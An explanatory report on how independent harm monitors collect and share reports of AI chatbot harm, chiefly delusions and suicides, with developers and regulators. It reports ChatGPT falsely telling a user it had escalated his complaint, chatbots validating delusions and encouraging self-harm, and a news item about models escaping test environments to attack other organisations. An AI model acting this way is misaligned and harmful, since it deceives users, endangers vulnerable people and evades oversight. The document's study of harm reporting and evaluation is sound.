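# Sharing third-party reports of AI harm with developers and regulators

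## Who collects reports of AI harm and where the reports can go

When an AI system harms someone, that person or a relative may report it to an organization other than the company behind the system. The harm may be a wrongful arrest after a false face match, a crash involving a robotaxi, or a breakdown after weeks of conversation with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A harm report is an account of such harm, or of AI behaviour that has not hurt anyone yet but probably will. Public databases, university research teams, campaign groups and support groups collect these reports. A "harm monitor" is any such collector that is independent of the companies whose products it studies.

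A monitor that receives a report has to decide who else should see it, when, and in what form. It can send the report to the company, a public regulator, both or neither, and there is no common practice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve channels for reporting AI problems and concluded that the groups running them rarely pass reports on.

### The five parties and what they want

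The person who submits a report (the reporter) is often not the person whose harm or conversation it describes (the affected person). *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm to mental health. Affected people sent 95 of them. Of the other 90, 40 came from first-degree relatives (parents, siblings or children), 27 from partners, and the rest from friends, former partners, in-laws and others.

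People who report AI harm often want the fault fixed before it affects anyone else. In 2025, nearly a month of conversations with ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Once he no longer believed this, he tried to alert OpenAI so that the company could correct the behaviour for other users. He typed his complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that this reply was false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had worked through the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. People who report harm may also want to know that a person has read their report.

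The affected person's wishes are harder to generalise about. Some want what the reporter wants, while others would hate a stranger to read any of the account or do not agree that anything went wrong. Loss of insight, the failure to recognise one's own illness, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues read than in the first-hand ones. They suggest that people in an acute delusional episode may not see it as one, though relatives may also be reporting the more severe cases. In four of the second-hand reports, the affected person had died by suicide.

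A harm monitor wants reports that are similar enough to show a pattern, and it needs people to keep trusting it with them. A regulator, meaning a public body with legal powers over the company, wants to know how widespread a harm is and whether anyone broke a rule. Regulators also have their own sources, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act are beginning to require companies to report incidents. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes this mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting and citizen reporting. In voluntary reporting, individuals and groups follow published guidelines and usually report to a government agency or a professional body. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations, and it supplies most of harm monitors' material. When CSET surveyed the field, it found only two organisations actively collecting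 reports of AI incidents from citizens.

The developer is the company that trains the model or runs the product. These can be two companies, but the difference only occasionally matters. Developers want to reproduce the failure, and they told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, because laws differ from place to place. Most reporting forms collect little more than the model's name, and people who report harms asked for short, simple forms. The developer also has its own record of what the user and the chatbot wrote, which no other party has, until it deletes that record.

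### Four kinds of monitor

The AI Incident Database is the best-known collection that editors build mainly from news stories. Two of its editors describe its rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Editors record "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" without ruling on whether they are true. They file each source and then attach it to a numbered incident, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. They prefer public documents such as court filings and regulators' notices, then independent journalism, and they accept a first-hand social media post when nothing better exists. They leave out the names of private people whose identity adds nothing to the account.

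Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, bringing the numbering to 1618. Eleven of the new entries involve chatbots and dangers such as self-harm, violence or delusions. These figures are a poor guide to how often such things happen. For example, the batch includes many entries from Kosovo because one editor noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection that software fills from the news. In autumn 2026 it held about 17,629 incidents and hazards.

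A private report has no obvious way into either collection until somebody publishes it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190* concerns Sophie Rottenberg, who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before she took her own life at 29. The entry rests on two press articles. One is an essay by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, in *The New York Times*, where few bereaved parents can publish. The editors dated the incident to the essay's publication because the essay first brought ChatGPT's part in the story to public attention.

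Research groups can accept private material, including whole conversations, but most of it stays with them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, gathered 391,562 messages from 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers published statistics, short summaries and brief quotations, and they will not release the full logs. The OECD's software then picked up press coverage of the study, and a single entry with a machine-written summary, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, covers all 19 people.

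Campaign groups that test products can gather evidence without waiting for reports. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that works in Britain and the United States, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Because no affected person appears in a tester's transcript, the group can give the full text to the developer, a regulator or a newspaper without exposing anyone. However, a test can only show how a chatbot responds to an invented teenager, not that a real one came to harm.

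Support groups have the closest contact with the people harmed. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old Quebecer, started the Human Line Project, a grassroots advocacy organisation in Canada, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. Brooks helped found the project's support group, which had around 200 members when WAER (2026), an American public radio station, covered it. Members include people recovering from their own delusions, as well as friends and relatives.

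The project also runs a web form, which received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin and colleagues studied 185 of them. The relatives' version of the form has thirteen items, including the platform, the country, the relationship to the affected person and a list of harms to tick. It doesn't ask which version of the model was involved or whether the affected person knows about the report. The project removed names and other identifiers and sent the rest to King's College London under an agreement that allowed only non-commercial academic study. Withholding contact details protected the families, but it also meant that the researchers could not ask them for a missing date or for the conversation itself.

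None of these monitors sells chatbots, but some have ties to companies that do. OpenAI supported the work of Moore and colleagues with a gift and credits for using its models, and Google also gave credits. Two members of the King's team declare OpenAI funding for other research. These ties don't discredit the findings, but a reporter who distrusts the developer might want to know about them before submitting a report.

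### Incident, hazard, flaw, vulnerability

Reporting forms use four words for what has gone wrong, and not always consistently. The definitions that Longpre and colleagues adopt run roughly as follows:

- An **incident** is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.
- A **hazard** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.
- A **vulnerability** is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but the word belongs to security specialists, who use it for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
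- A **flaw** is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction between an incident, which is actual harm, and a hazard, which is potential harm. The AI Incident Database's editors instead call a hazard an "issue", and they count some near misses as incidents. For example, if a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the editors record an incident even though nobody lost anything.

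### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it will serve for comparing the options on the same facts.

A woman writes to a harm monitor about her brother, a 34-year-old paramedic in a town of 30,000 people. He developed delusions during six weeks of talking to a chatbot and was then hospitalized. She attaches 400 pages that she copied from his account, though nobody has asked him for permission to share them.

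Most of this case would be familiar to the Human Line Project. Its form lists "sibling" as a relationship, the median age in the reports from King's was 35, and hospital admission was a common outcome. The 400 pages are unusual, since the form for relatives lists no place to attach a conversation. Those pages make the report valuable to a developer, but they also put the brother at risk.

The brother's illness and admission are an incident if the chatbot contributed to them, which his sister believes but cannot prove. If the chatbot agreed with his beliefs and elaborated on them, that tendency is a flaw, and it is a hazard to the next user in a similar state. A monitor counting cases cares most about the incident. An engineer at the developer would look for the flaw, and would find the chatbot's replies much more useful than the sister's description of the illness.

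### Five forms of release

A report's form of release is how much of it is shared. The least revealing form is a count, which gives only the number of reports that share some feature. For example, Morrin and colleagues published that 102 of their 185 reports described delusions. A structured summary gives the main facts of a single report under fixed headings, without the conversation. The AI Incident Database's public entries come close to this, with fields for developer, system and harmed party and a description of about 500 characters.

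Beyond that point, the recipient sees the transcript, the word-for-word record of the conversation. A redacted transcript leaves out names and other identifying details, while a full transcript includes them. Moore and colleagues received some of their logs in redacted form through the Human Line Project, which had identifiers removed first, with the users' consent. Adler read Brooks's full transcript, which runs to more than a million words, because Brooks chose to share it.

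A monitor can also send a pointer, which is an account name or conversation number that the developer can use to find its own record. In the paramedic's case, the five forms would contain the following.

| Form of release | What the recipient would get |
|---|---|
| Count | One more case in a total, such as "reports this quarter of delusions followed by hospital admission" |
| Structured summary | The product; six weeks of use; a man in his thirties; delusions; a hospital admission; a sibling as the source; two or three sentences on how the chatbot behaved |
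| Redacted transcript | The 400 pages without his name, his sister's, the town or his employer; his beliefs and the chatbot's replies would still be there |
| Full transcript | The 400 pages exactly as his sister copied them, including anything he wrote about his family, his colleagues or his patients |
| Pointer | The name of his account or the number of a conversation, and no text at all |

The first four rows run from least to most revealing. The pointer has no fixed place among them because what it reveals depends on who holds it. A journalist can learn nothing from a conversation number, and a regulator can learn little unless the law lets it demand the record. The developer can look up the number in its own systems and read the conversation, possibly along with messages the sister never copied, the account details and the model version behind each reply. Its staff could also check whether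 her 400 pages are genuine, which the monitor cannot do. A pointer therefore reveals more than the full transcript to the developer, but less than a structured summary to almost everyone else. It stops working once the record is gone, for instance if the brother comes home from hospital and deletes his history, and the company keeps no copy.

The monitor now has the sister's letter and the 400 pages, and must decide whether to share the report with the chatbot's developer and, if so, in which of these forms.

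## The argument for sending reports to developers

A harm monitor that passes a report to the developer hopes that the company will fix whatever went wrong. That hope rests on four premises:

1. Only the developer can change the model.
2. The developer does not already know about the problem.
3. The developer will act on what it receives.
4. Sending reports does not cost the monitor its independence or put people off reporting.

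Sending a report to the developer wastes effort if the developer cannot fix the problem, already knows about it or ignores the report. It does harm if it gives the developer influence over the monitor or deters people from reporting.

### Only the developer can change the model

A developer's training choices largely determine how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, calls the relevant features "dials of belief". They include flattery, memory, personalisation and emotional expressiveness. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper *The Observer*, gives an example of how quickly a company can change them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, warmer and more agreeable. Users soon posted its replies, including one congratulating a user who claimed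 to have stopped taking medication and left their family. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which no regulator, doctor or relative could have done.

The same investigation covers an experiment by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York. Nicholls tested five models with a simulated user whose beliefs became steadily more delusional. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 consistently validated the delusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 responded safely throughout, and did better as the user's messages became more alarming. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so the fault looks like something a developer can fix.

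However, other people can sometimes prevent the harm without changing the model. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, talked to Grok for hours at a time and became psychotic. His family encouraged him to spend time on his laptop because nothing else kept him still. After detaining him, his doctors let him use his devices, and he went on talking to Grok. Neither his family nor his doctors realised that the chatbot might be making him worse. A warning to hospitals and families might have helped Jim sooner than a new version of Grok, so a monitor that has told the developer may still have good reason to tell others.

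### The developer does not already know

OpenAI knows that some of its users become unwell. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though it has since said that the estimate may change significantly. The paramedic's case would add only one to that total, so his sister's report is useful to the developer only if it contains something that the company's own records and staff have missed.

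When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to hurt someone else, a small team of staff reviews the conversation. The team can ban the account, and the company may call the police if the threat is serious and imminent, according to a company post quoted by Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) takes this figure from another company post, which gives no breakdown.

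Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to read. One worker, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) found from leaked documents that other people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, but people reading for that purpose are not necessarily looking for signs of illness.

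Staff who have read a conversation can still lack a crucial fact. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user's violent conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they thought the material was fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy. The company banned the account, but two days later the user logged in to a second one and continued for months. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI established that both accounts belonged to the same person only after the killings.

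These details come from 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. OpenAI says it has since improved how it assesses threats and spots returning users, and that it would report the account to the police under its current rules. Anyone close to the user who had noticed the continuing conversations would have had information the company's investigators lacked.

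Companies also miss harms they are not looking for. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace one of the first signs of trouble to March 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to the Khaleej Times, which reprinted the article. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

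The article reports that nearly 50 people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, according to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site. The emails to Altman were easy to misread because the senders were delighted with the product. Their partners or parents would probably have described the same conversations very differently.

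Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Allan Brooks. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

A family's knowledge and a developer's records may barely overlap. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, while her parents assumed that job hunting explained her anxiety. After her death, her parents knew the outcome of a conversation that OpenAI had on record. To the company, a user who dies can look much like one who loses interest, because the messages stop in both cases. Her mother, Laura Reiley, has since urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's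 *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. OpenAI responded that it is working with clinicians to strengthen its safeguards.

Relatives also notice things that classifiers aren't built to detect. A classifier is software that sorts material into categories, which someone has to choose in advance. In an October 2025 document, OpenAI lists scams, dangerous challenges for minors, and the promotion of self-harm and eating disorders among the uses it prohibits and tries to detect. Jim's family saw him stop sleeping and talk erratically, and then saw one emergency department after another send him home. These events might not appear in a chat log, and they don't break a usage policy. Pollak's research suggests that the danger often builds up over long conversations rather than in the moments of acute crisis that existing safeguards are meant to catch.

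The developer therefore probably has the paramedic's conversation but does not know that he went into hospital. It also has no particular reason to single that conversation out from millions of others until somebody points to it.

### How a report reaches a developer

Longpre and colleagues also argue that developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves, especially when people use a product in ways its makers did not foresee. Outsiders can bring expertise the company lacks, and they are independent of it. However, their reports have to reach someone who can use them, and many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

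Developers run four of the twelve channels the team compared, and security organisations and incident databases run most of the others. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three channels accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight have some arrangement for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations.

That last figure is less encouraging than it seems, because the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Anyone who finds a flaw that affects several chatbots has to tell each company separately.

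The developers' own channels compare as follows.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Sharing or coordination | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

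HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle security reports for other companies. OpenAI's "Report Content" form is the only one of the four channels meant for a case like the paramedic's, and it is also the most closed.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety, security and policy groups, and similar organisations. None came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the resulting design mostly reflects the needs of researchers and companies.

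That design, FLARE-AI, is a web form that can send one report to many recipients. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and stops, because even possessing such material can be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in up to thirty fields, six of which are required, and the software turns the answers into a standardized report.

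FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, so the reporter can download the report without sharing it. The reporter can also send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinating bodies. The software suggests suitable recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the reporter names a particular model, for example, that model's developer goes on the distribution list.

FLARE-AI thus lets the reporter decide who receives a report. This works well for a security researcher who found a flaw by testing a model, because no one else's secrets are involved, but less well for the paramedic's sister, who would be choosing who reads her brother's conversations. It also does not prepare reports for regulators such as the European Union's AI Office, though some recipients can forward reports to them.

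OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and one of its authors works at Google. Their involvement may make companies more willing to accept the reports it sends. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers, but they leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or helps recipients deal with reports faster.

### The developer will act on what it receives

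After ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had escalated his complaint, he wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described a severe psychological impact, warned that other users might not get away in time and offered his full transcripts. He first received automated messages, then a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

Brooks asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about chatbots making mistakes and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with files of excerpts, and again nobody engaged with the details. Adler has some sympathy for the company, which receives an enormous number of questions and has many support staff who are not equipped to help users in crisis.

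The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group whose researchers had posed as 13-year-olds, tested OpenAI's "Report Content" form in September 2025. Its researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses one by one. They used the form because OpenAI directs people to it in an article on how it complies with the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

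The researchers then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks and received only one reply, seven days after the reports were submitted. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the reply did not identify which report it was answering, address the harmful content, or offer any next step.

The missing replies show that a user who files a report may have no way of finding out what became of it, but someone may still have read the reports. OpenAI says on its help pages that automated systems and a trained team review reports of problematic content. Since all 20 reports came from one account on one day, a reviewer may have treated them as a single complaint and sent a single answer. The company may also have changed something without telling the girl. The test is closer to one observation than to twenty because it involved one sender, one company and a narrow range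 of harms.

A better test would be to report some failures from many different accounts and leave a similar set unreported. If the reported failures had become rarer than the unreported ones a few months later, the reports would probably have had an effect, whether or not anyone had replied to them.

Some later tests looked at the product instead of the form. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that in October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that guardrails OpenAI had promised did not work as described. The same month, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered another failure of the company's protections for teenagers.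 We would expect these results whether OpenAI ignored reports or read them all and found the faults hard to fix.

There is some evidence that accounts of harm can move a company to act when other evidence has not. In autumn 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI worked with a team at MIT to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports had emerged of how badly some users were affected. The order of events suggests that the reports helped, though it doesn't prove that they made the difference.

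However, developers do not always act on good information. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees warned OpenAI executives about weak security around the company's models, but the executives pressed on to meet release dates. Some of the models later escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI also at first dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found, though it says it acts promptly on reported issues.

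A company can also lose customers by fixing a problem. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it protested so fiercely that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI did not retire the model permanently until February 2026.

A single letter to a support desk is therefore likely to get a stock reply. A monitor might do better by sending forty similar cases together to a named person on the safety team, because a pattern is harder to mistake for a problem with one user's settings. This is plausible, but none of these episodes tests it.

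### The monitor stays independent and people keep reporting

The fourth premise is the most disputed. The developer can bury a report if no one else receives it. It can also pass the report to its lawyers. OpenAI has argued in court that users who came to harm were breaching its terms of service. One of them was Adam Raine, who took his own life at 16 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The company also argues that his family's complaint quoted his chats selectively. If the paramedic sued, his sister's letter could have given the developer months to prepare its defence. The developer also fears that a report will put it on notice of a danger, so it may prefer not to receive one.

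A monitor could also come to depend on the company's goodwill. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how social media companies restricted outside researchers' access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. The companies had granted access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it at any time.

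This comparison only partly fits a harm monitor, which can send reports without needing any data from the company. But if the monitor wants something back, such as confirmation that a transcript is genuine or news of a fix, it might soften its public criticism to keep its contacts.

A monitor can also lose its contacts at a developer. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and they fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so. The three have an obvious grievance, but a monitor that relied on one friendly employee would be vulnerable to this kind of change.

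The supply of reports may be even more fragile. Some people with chatbot-related delusions believe that the companies behind the chatbots are watching them. If they discovered that a support group had sent their story to one of these companies, they might never trust the group again. Others have reason to hesitate because a developer can ban a user or call the police. According to Al-Sibai, the public reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it might refer users who threatened others to the police. A sister who fears that her letter could bring officers to her brother's door may decide not to write it. No one knows how many people would stay silent for these reasons.

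A monitor can reduce these risks without asking the company for anything. For example, it can send a copy of the report to a regulator at the same time, so that the developer cannot later deny having received it. Some authorities already want this kind of information. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). But sending a copy to the authorities does not reassure people who fear them, and it may make the company's lawyers more cautious about replying.

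The monitor can also set a deadline for an answer by announcing that it will publish its findings after a certain date, with or without a reply. Consumer finance companies already have to answer complaints by a deadline, but a monitor has no legal power to enforce one.

A Reuters investigation into harmful chatbots at Meta prompted responses from both the company and regulators, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026). Private advice seems to carry less weight than publicity. OpenAI's council of wellbeing experts opposed a planned feature for pornographic conversations, but the company initially went ahead. It shelved the plan only after employees and investors also objected, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Observer* investigation.

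Finally, the monitor can publish how often each developer responds, which would let reporters see which companies take reports seriously. It would be more informative to publish how many reports led to a stated result, such as a fix, a failed attempt to reproduce the problem or a refusal with reasons, because a developer can easily raise its response rate without dealing with the reports. An automatic acknowledgement would have given OpenAI a perfect score in CCDH's test. Brooks received several replies, but none dealt with what he had reported.

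Even then, a developer can say it lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion. When *The Observer* asked Google about Nicholls's findings on Gemini, the company replied that it could not fully assess them because it had "not seen the conversations or prompt". A monitor that sent only a summary of the paramedic's case could expect the same answer.

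## How much of a conversation a developer needs

Google's answer was convenient for Google but also partly right. An engineer can do some parts of fixing a chatbot from a summary, but other parts are nearly impossible without the conversation itself. How much a developer needs depends on how far along the fix is.

### From report to fix

An engineer who takes up a harm report has to confirm that the chatbot behaved as described, reproduce the behaviour, find the cause, write a test, make a change and rerun the test.

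| Step | What the engineer needs | Form of release that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the behaviour | The product, the dates and the replies that caused concern | A few pages of redacted transcript |
| Reproduce it | Model version, date, access route, settings, stored memory and the earlier turns | Pointer, or a full transcript with a note of the other details |
| Find the cause | All of the above, plus the hidden instructions and what the safety filter did | Pointer |
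| Write a test | A stretch of conversation that sets off the failure, and a rule for scoring replies | Redacted transcript |
| Change something | The cause, and how common and serious the failure is | Counts and structured summaries |
| Run the test again | The test | Nothing further |

The access route is the way the user reached the model, for example through a website or a programming interface (API).

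To confirm a report, someone has to compare the chatbot's replies with what the company wants it to do. Summaries are a poor basis for this because small differences in wording can change the meaning. According to the OECD's machine-written entry on the Stanford-led study of 19 users, chatbots "often encouraged or facilitated self-harm". The study's own figure is 9.9% of the cases in which a user had expressed suicidal thoughts. If the paramedic's sister writes that the chatbot "went along with" her brother, she could mean it told him his beliefs were true, or only that it sympathised with his distress.

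Reproducing the behaviour is harder because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in twenty, an engineer needs about sixty attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure (the chance of sixty harmless replies in a row is 0.95^60, or about 5%).

The randomness also compounds because each reply depends on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. A small difference on the first day can change everything that follows, so an engineer who knew only the brother's opening question could not reproduce what the chatbot wrote in the sixth week. Some products also store notes about the user and add them to later conversations. These notes influence replies but don't appear in the text that a relative would copy. Users can also carry material from one conversation to another. One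 participant in the Stanford-led study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its "personality", then pasted it into one conversation after another. Anyone trying to reproduce the later conversations would need that message.

Engineers can avoid some of this by replaying a real conversation up to a chosen point and generating only the next reply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, 50.3% of its new replies showed behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, compared with 86.2% of the original replies.

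Some of that drop was bound to happen because the team had picked these conversations for their bad replies, and new replies from the same model will usually look better than the worst of the originals. The replay also lacked whatever hidden instructions and stored memories ChatGPT had originally used, and the version of GPT-4o may have been different. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. So if a developer replays the paramedic's conversation and gets a sensible reply, that doesn't show that his sister was wrong.

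Earlier turns also affect how a model responds. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after Moore, Mock and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. This is a problem for any monitor that hopes to send a redacted transcript, because the longer transcripts that would be most useful to an engineer are also the hardest to de-identify. The main test used stretches of at most 20 messages, partly because people could check those by hand for names and other identifying details. The researchers considered it infeasible to de-identify the longer versions reliably, and did not release them.

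The date of a conversation and how the user accessed the model can matter as much as the model's name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT and another model playing a troubled user. Half went through the API, which most researchers use, and for the other half research assistants pasted each message into the ChatGPT website. OpenAI offers the API versions so that people can study how the website's models behave, yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. On the website, it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and in the opposite direction.

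The team also compared its October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with those that Sam Paech, a team member, got from the same 14 opening prompts in August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October the balance had reversed. A report that names only "GPT-5" could refer to either version. A relative is much more likely to know the date of a conversation than the version number, and the developer can use the date to look up which version it was running, unless it was testing several at once.

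### Finding the cause

A bad reply can come from the model or from the product around it. That product usually includes a system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), a filter for dangerous messages, and perhaps a memory feature. The remedy depends on which part caused the problem. Retraining a model is a large job, while an engineer can edit a system prompt in minutes.

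These can be hard to tell apart. In spring 2026, for example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. According to LeadDev, a technology publication, Anthropic eventually found three causes, none of them in the models themselves. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction that limited how much the assistant could write between actions.

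Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in his blog that the bug occurred only when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour away. A user who reported that Claude had become forgetful would have been correct, but adding "after I came back from lunch" would have given the engineers something to try. Few people know which detail will matter, and the developer's own record includes details nobody thought to mention.

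### Turning a conversation into a test

Once engineers know what triggers the failure, they can save a conversation that causes it and test every later model on it. In December 2025 Anthropic described tests built from conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users had shared through its feedback button. In some of these conversations, older models had responded badly. Anthropic had newer models take over partway through, which is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have already written. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

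The results were much worse on a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this could feel excessive to users. To weigh a trade-off like this, a developer needs to know how many people the failure hurts and how badly, which it can't learn from one transcript. Anthropic also ran these tests without its system prompt, so the scores apply to the models rather than the product people use.

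OpenAI does something similar on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They had a new model write the next reply in each sampled conversation, counted the failures, and compared the count with what happened after release. When the frequency of a type of failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

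Its worst miss was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. After release, this happened 21 times as often as predicted, mostly because the test set-up differed from the real product. So even with its own logs and model, OpenAI could not always recreate ChatGPT. The method will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations if it samples only one million, but a relative who has seen the failure can tell the developer where to look.

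### What 19 people's conversations showed

Moore and colleagues studied the largest body of such conversations outside a company. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people to upload their chat logs through an online survey, which they advertised publicly, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were difficult to process or showed no sign of delusions. All 19 users were deluded, but this follows from the selection criteria and is not a finding.

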